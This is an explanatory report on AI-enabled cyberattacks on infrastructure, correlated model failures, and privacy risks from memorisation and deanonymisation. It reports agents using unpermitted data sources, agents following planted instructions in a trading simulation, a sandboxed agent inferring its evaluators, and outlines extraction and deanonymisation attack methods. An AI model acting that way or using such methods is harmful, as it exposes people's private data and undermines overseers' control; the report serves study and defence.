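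While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a system connected to the industrial side as a potentially critical target, apparently without the attacker pointing it out. It then looked for a way into the industrial side but did not get in, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems. The models used publicly known methods and invented no new industrial attack.

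As in the laboratory tests, the models saved the attacker time and expertise and relied on ordinary weaknesses, but this time the barrier between office and plant held. We can't tell from one failed attempt how often that barrier would hold, and Dragos, like the firms that ran those tests, earns money from industrial security.

Over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. The incidents show that some plants are already weak enough for attackers to damage, so a model would not need extraordinary skill to cause more harm.

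### How far the tests carry over to real plants

A well-defended plant should be harder to attack than any of these test networks. A security team can notice an intruder, disconnect a computer or change a password, and AISI's early ranges had no such team. Agents may also be bad at avoiding detection. In a September 2026 test by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A few months later the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, so "hardened" evidently covers different levels of protection.

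Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the Zero Energy results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

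Booz Allen's models mainly exploited known weaknesses, using default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands as a skilled engineer could have done. This is little reassurance, because many plants have not fixed those weaknesses. The recent damage at water utilities suggests that a small local operator may be more like an undefended test range than a well-defended plant.

Speed is the better reason for alarm. An attack that reaches the control zone in 16 minutes could be over before a security team that works office hours has read the first warning. Lower costs could also increase the number of attackers. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than an expert's wages for 20 hours. Criminals who once ignored small waterworks because they lacked the skills or the reward was too low might now try to attack them.

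The models are also improving quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks they could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI says those two models prompted international warnings. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued one in June 2026. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027.

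The evidence supports more concern about weakly protected plants than about well-defended ones. Agents can already do much of the work of an industrial attack, and the main gap in the evidence is how they perform when defenders try to stop them.

### Using the same abilities for defence

Defenders can use agents to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's Logan Graham as saying that Project Glasswing's participants had found many thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for weaknesses, and fixed several real problems. Plants may benefit more slowly than offices, because updating a controller can mean stopping the process it runs.

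Models can also help after an intrusion. In *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, the industrial security company Insane Cyber gave a frontier model a real investigation that would have taken one of its best analysts about 120 hours. The model produced a solid first pass in about ten minutes. A first pass still needs checking, and the company has an interest in the result.

Spotting an attack without help has proved harder. In April 2026 the security vendor Simbian asked 11 models to find attacks hidden in realistic computer records, and none passed, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). Those models are now several generations old. But an attacking agent needs only one way in, while a defending agent has to pick out a few suspicious actions from a huge amount of normal activity, without raising so many false alarms that operators ignore it.

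Some of the most useful protections involve no AI. The NCSC advises companies to remove unnecessary internet connections, fix known flaws within hours, and practise isolating and restoring their systems. In a plant, a switch that only someone standing beside the motor can turn would stop an agent from starting the motor remotely. A gauge with no connection to the control network would let operators check whether the readings on their screens were correct.

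## What could fail when infrastructure operators and banks depend on AI?

Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker. An operator might trust a wrong answer from an AI system, or might have forgotten how to run the plant by hand if the system stops working. If many power companies or banks use the same model, one error could affect all of them simultaneously. That would be the worst case for society, because a power grid or banking system can usually cope with one failure but not with many at once.

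### Operators who trust the AI too much

Suppose an AI system monitors a generator's sensors and warns the operator when something looks wrong. If it misses a fault, an operator who has stopped checking the gauges will miss it too. Frequent false alarms will distract the operator and may lead to mistakes. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned of both problems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

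They also warned that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Nobody would notice this loss while the AI was working. A more reliable system might make the loss worse, because operators would have fewer chances to practise.

The agencies advise plants to train staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear. If the AI fails, the plant should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Language models can invent plausible but false information, so the agencies think these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Simpler predictive models are more common near the machinery. Language models are typically used in the business offices, so their mistakes would usually have to get past a person before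 affecting equipment.

The guidance describes these risks but does not measure them. Some evidence comes from other fields. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper about chatbots in museums, cites two experiments from 2024. In one, people in a military simulation trusted an AI too much when deciding whether to kill suspected enemies. In the other, on finance, people relied too much on advice merely because they knew it came from an AI. Trained plant operators know their equipment well and may be harder to mislead.

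A more direct test would put experienced operators in a control-room simulator, give half of them an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong, and count the faults each group misses. Testing for loss of skill would take longer, because operators would have to use the assistant for months before researchers switched it off and compared them with colleagues who had never had it.

### How researchers test AI for the power grid

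Grid operators have good reasons to want help from AI. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes control-room staff who must move between several screens, run simulations and interpret the results under time pressure. It proposes an assistant in which a language model plans the work and conventional software does the calculations. An earlier system, GridMind, also pairs AI agents with conventional software, which calculates how power should flow and what would happen if part of the grid failed.

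This division of labour should prevent many arithmetic errors. But the model could still run the wrong simulation or misreport the result, and an operator may find a mistake more convincing when the numbers behind it are correct.

The French grid operator RTE is exploring a similar approach for planning studies, which are less urgent than live control. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) describe connecting agents to RTE's simulation software through MCP, a standard that also gives agents access to browsers and payments. They want engineers to supervise the agents, and they outline an evaluation that would combine technical measurements with the engineers' feedback.

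Governments are building places to run such evaluations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced a testbed called Mjölnir in April. A power company or supplier uploads an AI model, and the testbed attacks it to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely or leak data, and how well it works when something else has failed. Users can compare models on the same tests before they choose one.

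In July the U.S. Department of Energy added Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents. According to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), testers can change a system's instructions, tools or surroundings and measure the effect of each change. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails, which shows how much margin it had in a way that a simple pass mark would not.

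Neither announcement gives any results. Both describe tests of AI systems rather than of the people who use them, so a model could do well on Mjölnir and still leave its operators unable to take over from it.

### Being right once and being right every time

A control room needs an assistant that is right every time, but most benchmarks give a model credit for each question it gets right on a single attempt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and put each question to 18 models several times.

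The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they gave at least one right answer in every group of question variants. On average, they answered every variant correctly on every attempt in only 85.8% of groups. The best model did so in 92.4%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. This could matter to an operator who asks a model to read a dial or interpret a screenshot.

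A model with 98% accuracy is still likely to make mistakes in a job with many small decisions. If its errors were independent, it would answer 100 questions without a mistake only about 13% of the time (0.98^100). In practice, errors probably cluster on certain kinds of question. That would make a perfect run more likely, but the model would also keep failing on the same questions, whichever company asked them.

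These figures are not failure rates for a real plant, because the researchers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and none of the tasks involved running industrial equipment.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose ten power companies each use an AI system that gives a dangerously wrong answer in 1% of emergencies. If the systems fail independently, the probability that all ten fail in the same emergency is 10⁻²⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten use the same model and every failure comes from an error in that model, the probability could be as high as 1%. It might be lower, because the companies would have different data and some of their staff might catch the mistake.

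Even if the shared error caused only a tenth of each company's failures, all ten companies would fail together in about 0.1% of emergencies, 10¹⁷ times as often as if their failures were independent. Each company would fail 1% of the time in every case, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the danger.

Economists and computer scientists call this reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a field in which one disease can kill every plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still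 available.

If two firms use the same algorithm to hire from the same candidates, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had made its own ranking, it would often have got its own first choice, who would be better on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' staff and that both firms would choose to use, even though they would hire better people overall if neither did. This happens only if the algorithm's advantage is modest, since a perfect algorithm would find the two best candidates.

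The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But these models concern the average quality of decisions. In infrastructure, it also matters whether failures happen at the same time, because ten power failures at once can do far more than ten times the damage of one.

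### Do different models make different mistakes?

Having companies use different models is a useful precaution only if the models make different mistakes, and several studies have found that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected from random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even across companies.

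Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Newer models share many errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, instead of the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent.

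The researchers used a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For the three frontier models *ρ* was 0.56, so the effective number was 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A company that consulted all three would get little more independent evidence than if it consulted one.

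Question difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation among frontier models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how weaker open-weight models did, the correlation hardly changed on their main set of questions. Combining six frontier models with five of the weaker ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, so diversity can reduce accuracy somewhat.

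If two power companies' systems each failed 1% of the time and their failures had the same correlation of 0.56, both would fail together about 0.56% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Nobody has shown that errors in a control room would be as correlated as errors in judging text, but even a much lower correlation would make it a mistake to assume the failures are independent.

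Long before language models, engineers tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers do this to test whether their versions would fail independently. A later partial replication found that versions did not fail independently, though voting between them could still improve reliability. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and many of the versions again failed together. A power company that wants a backup for its AI would therefore do better with a simple mechanical limit or a trained person than with a second model.

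### Could similar trading agents make a crash worse?

AI agents already have many tools for moving money. Similar agents might respond to bad news in the same way, by all selling. The price would fall, and they might treat the fall as more bad news and sell again. Traders who disagreed with one another would be more likely to stop the fall, because some of them would buy.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each agent's trading into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out when there are many agents. If they have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to swing) is

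*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N*

where *σ*² is the variance for one agent and *N* is the number of agents. Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the first term was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of agents could remove only the other half.

More capable pairs of models had more similar remainders, and whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. This trend is tentative because it is based on only seven models.

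The researchers then simulated a market for one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similar behaviour helped as long as they had good information.

Next, the researchers gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

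This shows how a shared false belief could turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but the test was extreme. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether models would follow planted instructions. Every agent saw the same false comments, and each market used only one language model. The markets also had no well-informed human traders, who could have profited by buying the asset when it was too cheap. Real markets have such traders, though they may not have enough money to stop a large fall.

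Similar algorithms caused trouble before language models existed. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the stock market.

Financial authorities are also worried about how few companies supply the models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has identified this concentration as a possible source of systemic risk. If a major supplier had an outage, many banks would lose the same service at once, and their staff would have to manage without it. A bank that used several models might still depend on one cloud company to run them.

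Stress tests could show how well banks would cope if their AI models failed together, but *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that current tests examine economic scenarios and leave this risk out. It proposes giving banks' models the same misleading signal, measuring how similarly they respond, and tracing how those responses would move prices and trigger further trades. The proposal comes from a theoretical model and would need to be tested on banks' real systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

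### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations had serious computer failures within a week. It was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013, according to an analysis in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). Many people suspected AI, but officials and companies gave explanations that had little in common.

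| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office software | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which stopped departures across the US for over four hours | Overloaded old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and other services | A faulty internal update |
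| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance and security patches |

The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that these outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. An AI system could still have contributed by writing faulty code, making a bad decision, or finding a security flaw that people then hurried to fix.

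Hurried software fixes may have caused the NSA outage. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, prompting urgent calls for updates. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on this patching, after which some systems did not restart properly. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the AI worked as intended, and finding the flaws may still have made computers safer overall.

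Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or agents, but it did not say what the network fix was for. If the fix addressed a flaw that AI had found, AI would have contributed indirectly to the outage, and Microsoft's statement could still be true. Outsiders can't check this without the company's records.

Faulty updates also caused large outages before AI was finding many flaws. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airports around the world (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). To estimate how much AI adds to the problem, researchers would need to know how many updates it has prompted and whether those updates fail more often than others. Companies could help by stating in incident reports whether AI wrote, approved or prompted the change that failed.

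## What personal information can a model reveal or work out?

A model can expose personal information in three ways. It may repeat text it memorised in training. It may work out facts it wasn't given, such as where someone lives or who wrote an anonymous post. And if it has access to a person's email, files or past conversations, it may pass private details to the wrong people. Each risk needs its own test, because a model that has memorised nothing about a person might still identify them from their posts.

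### Text that models memorise

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge collection of documents. The model mostly learns general patterns, but storing some passages word for word also improves its predictions. It is more likely to memorise passages that appear many times. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, depending on the model, the data and the method.

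*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

An attacker would not usually have the training documents, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that outsiders could still extract memorised text from GPT-2. They picked out 1,800 outputs they suspected were memorised and confirmed that over 600 were exact copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

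Chatbots later seemed safer, because companies train them to hold a conversation rather than continue a document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that this training had only hidden the problem. When they told ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, it sometimes stopped behaving like a chatbot and produced training text. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. They checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9%.

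An ordinary test would have missed most of this memorised text. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages they knew it had memorised, it completed only 3.5% of them. Their attack worked only on that model. They gave OpenAI time to respond before they published.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four newer commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

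These results show that commercial safeguards could still fail in 2025, but they are a poor guide to personal data. Copies and quotations of a famous book are all over the web, whereas a private person's phone number may appear only once.

### How much of it is personal data?

Researchers usually measure leaks of personal data on open models with public training data, where they can check whether an email address was in the data or the model made it up. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training data. When given the text that came before each item, the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

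Some of these successes may be good guesses. If a document mentions Maria Lopez and her employer, a model could guess her work email address without having memorised it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such hints in 32 languages. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. Nearly all the successes came from prompts that already contained much of the answer, and without those prompts the success rate fell almost to zero.

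One way to separate memory from guesswork is to compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with Wikipedia entries written before and after a model's training. The model reproduced about 7.5% of 10-token passages from the older entries and about 1.8% of those from the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text.

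Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They score each passage by how likely the model is to produce it, then calculate

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of unseen passages and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the passage under test. If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high, *p* is 1/100. An unseen passage would score that high only about 1% of the time, so the score is good evidence of memorisation.

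Subramani and colleagues did not compare their items with unseen ones, so the 13.6% probably includes some guesses and overstates how much Pythia had memorised. But guessing can't explain what Nasr and colleagues found, because they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that an older open model, given 5,000 blank email headers, produced 374 different addresses from its training data. Some of those could be guesses, since addresses at one company tend to follow a pattern.

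The evidence suggests that models rarely repeat a particular person's details, but even a very low rate could affect many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that Pythia's training data contained 12.6 million email addresses, including duplicates.

### Facts that nobody stated

A model can also infer personal details from harmless remarks. Someone who complains about missing the last tram after a daughter's graduation reveals something about their age and the kind of city they live in. A few more remarks about work and the weather might be enough to identify the city and estimate their income. Deleting names and addresses would not prevent this, because the clues are in the rest of the text.

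Researchers test whether a model can work out personal information by giving it posts by people whose details they already know and checking its guesses. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could infer location, occupation and income with high accuracy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a later system of four AI agents that got 85% to 92% of personal attributes right.

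### Finding the person behind a text

Enough personal details together can identify someone. An American study estimated that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of the US population. Older methods of deanonymisation, or identifying the people behind unnamed data, needed such facts in neat tables, but language models can work from ordinary posts.

Researchers measure success with two numbers:

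*precision* = correct identifications / all identifications made

*recall* = correct identifications / all people the model could have identified

A cautious attacker names someone only when the evidence is strong, which raises precision and lowers recall.

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and told the agent to find the person by searching the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87. This means that 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision) and that it identified 67% of the users (its recall). People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so recall would be lower for most anonymous accounts.

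For larger searches, the researchers used a series of steps instead of a single agent. One model summarised each person's posts, and software then picked the 100 most similar profiles. Another model chose the best match, and a third checked it and gave a confidence score. The researchers used this method to search 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles, and it found 45% of the matching accounts at 99% precision. A method from before language models found 0.1%.

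People who post more are easier to identify. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% for those with ten or more.

All the LinkedIn users had a Hacker News account to find, but most people do not. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

*precision* = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

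Here *π* is the share of people who have a matching account and *R* is recall. *W* is how often the attacker picks the wrong account for someone who has one, and *F* is how often the attacker picks an account for someone who has none. Suppose *R* is 50%, *W* is 5% and *F* is 1%. If everyone has a matching account, precision is 91%. If only one person in 100 does, precision falls to 32%, so most of the accounts the attacker picks are wrong.

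A stricter confidence threshold can reduce these errors. From another Reddit test, the researchers calculate that an attacker could keep 90% precision and 9% recall even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require *F* to be below about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure such a low rate.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published research and used a model with web search to look for the publications. It matched seven interviews to publications with high confidence, and Li confirmed six of the matches by hand. Some of these publications were dissertations with a single author, which identified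 the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews, and judged nine identifications correct and two wrong. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that passed their checks, while *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so these counts may include mistakes, and they don't show how many identifiable people the searches missed.

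To get round this problem, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Human judges could not tell them from real interviews. The best five model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Only 18% to 45% of all guesses from the six strongest setups were correct, but 89% to 97% of their most confident guesses were. An attacker could therefore keep only the confident guesses.

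Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, so they must have retained facts about those people from training. Wrong answers can also do harm, because when a model had found the right name but chose another answer, it usually named a different specific person.

| Study | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
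| Lermen and colleagues | Two small groups of Reddit users | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 987 LinkedIn users, among 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Li | 24 interviewed scientists | 25% | 86% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviewed scientists | 27% | 82% |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews, GPT-5.6 Terra's confident answers | At most 36% | About 94% |

The figures for real scientists depend on the researchers' own checks, and the people behind the artificial interviews had all published a lot about themselves. Some texts are also much harder to trace. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Still, removing names isn't enough to make long personal texts anonymous. This matters when a company passes on its users' conversations, as in the proposed sale of chats from the bankrupt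 companion service Character.AI.

### Agents that share too much

An agent with access to someone's email can read private information directly, without having to remember or infer it, so it needs to judge what to share and with whom. Many tests of this judgement use *contextual integrity*, the idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it.

By this standard, public information can still be shared inappropriately. Carlini and colleagues point out that the person whose contact details they extracted from GPT-2 had posted them online for a software project. Repeating those details in an unrelated conversation would break the terms on which the person shared them.

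Suppose an agent that knows a user's income and medical history fills in a bank loan application. It should include the income, which the bank needs to judge whether the user can repay, but leave out the medical history, even if the form has a box for additional information. If the same agent were booking an appointment with a specialist, it could share the medical history but should leave out the income.

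Several benchmarks use cases like this:

- *PrivacyLens* (2024) gives a model the record of a task that another agent has nearly finished, and checks whether the model's final action, such as sending an email, reveals something it shouldn't.
- Zharmagambetov (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tests whether agents on simulated websites use sensitive information only when a task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all used some unnecessarily.
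- CIMemories gives a model stored facts about an invented user and a series of tasks. For each task, a label says which facts are inappropriate to share, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains.

An agent leaks more personal information as it does more tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that, over 48 tasks on the CIMemories benchmark, a small open-weight model wrongly revealed about 26% of the user's attributes at least once. Special training kept the share below 5%. Results on this benchmark may be hard to reproduce, because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found that much of the released data has no labels.

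Newer benchmarks cover more recent frontier models. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate, but it still leaked personal information in 14.5% of scenarios when instructed to protect privacy. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found leak rates ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Refusals can also lower a model's leak rate. Kimi K2.6 leaked in 62% of all the computer tasks, but it refused 22% of them. It leaked in 80% of the tasks it attempted.

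The software around a model also affects how often it leaks information. *AgentCIScope* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in two agent programs, and it leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. When the researchers repeated the tasks, the share with at least one leak rose to 46% in Claude Code and 58% in OpenClaw. These figures can't be directly compared with those for Opus 4.7, which come from a benchmark with different tasks. People also disagree about what is private, so some of the leaks might not bother the user.

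An agent may also collect information that nobody meant it to have. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents lacking a fact they needed looked for it in sources they had no permission to use, much as OpenAI's agent did when a Medicare portal blocked it. Misleading instructions on a website could then get the agents to disclose what they had collected.

Even an isolated agent can learn a good deal about its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a 2026 test in which researchers put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. Despite their precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The test shows what an agent can work out from small clues, but it does not show that the agent told anyone. Such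 clues could also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence against memorisation is to remove personal data before training, but filters make mistakes. Subramani and colleagues used software that flagged about 1.3 million possible US phone numbers in Pythia's training data, and they estimate that only about 280,000 were real. Deleting every match would also remove harmless numbers, such as constants in computer code.

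*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee. Developers add random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Here *M* is the training process, *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ by one record, and *S* is any set of possible results. If *ε* is 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller *ε* gives more protection but needs more noise.

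This makes training slower and usually makes the model less accurate, partly because the noise hides rare facts. Carlini and colleagues described these drawbacks in 2020, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still describes a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If your phone number appears in 50 documents, protecting each document separately may not protect you. The method also doesn't stop a model from working out who wrote a text that someone gives it later.

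People who publish interviews or chats can edit them first. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their artificial interviews, chosen from those in which at least one setup had identified the person. On average, models identified the person in 75% of the original interviews and in 62% after software had masked names and similar details. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the masked interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34%, but the false details make the data less useful for research.

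Developers can also train models to refuse. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the average to 22%, the biggest fall in the experiment. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name. An attacker who writes the instructions would leave out the one about privacy. Refusals are also hard to enforce because an attacker can split the job into harmless-looking requests to summarise a text, search for publications and compare two profiles.

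Limiting access makes bulk attacks harder. Websites can restrict how fast anyone downloads posts, though this also obstructs honest researchers. Operators can similarly withhold files an agent doesn't need and use a second model to filter what it sees. Telling an agent to use as little data as possible is less effective. *GapLeak* found that such instructions only partly reduced leaks and made the agents worse at their tasks. In *PrivacyAlign*, a privacy instruction reduced leaks from every frontier model, but some models also left out more of the information they were supposed to include.

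### Could a patient human have done it anyway?

People could already do much of this without a model. The personal data that researchers extracted from GPT-2 were on the public web, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. One could argue that models therefore add little danger, because anyone determined enough could already find the person behind an account.

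That reply is reasonable for a single target, but much less so for thousands. Trying to identify all 1,250 interviewees would cost $625 at Li's maximum of 50 cents each. An investigator who spent two hours on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Two hours is only an illustration, since neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues timed people on the same task, but a person would have to work extraordinarily fast to compete.

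The attack also works on large groups. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%. They project recall of about 45% for a million accounts but have not tested this.

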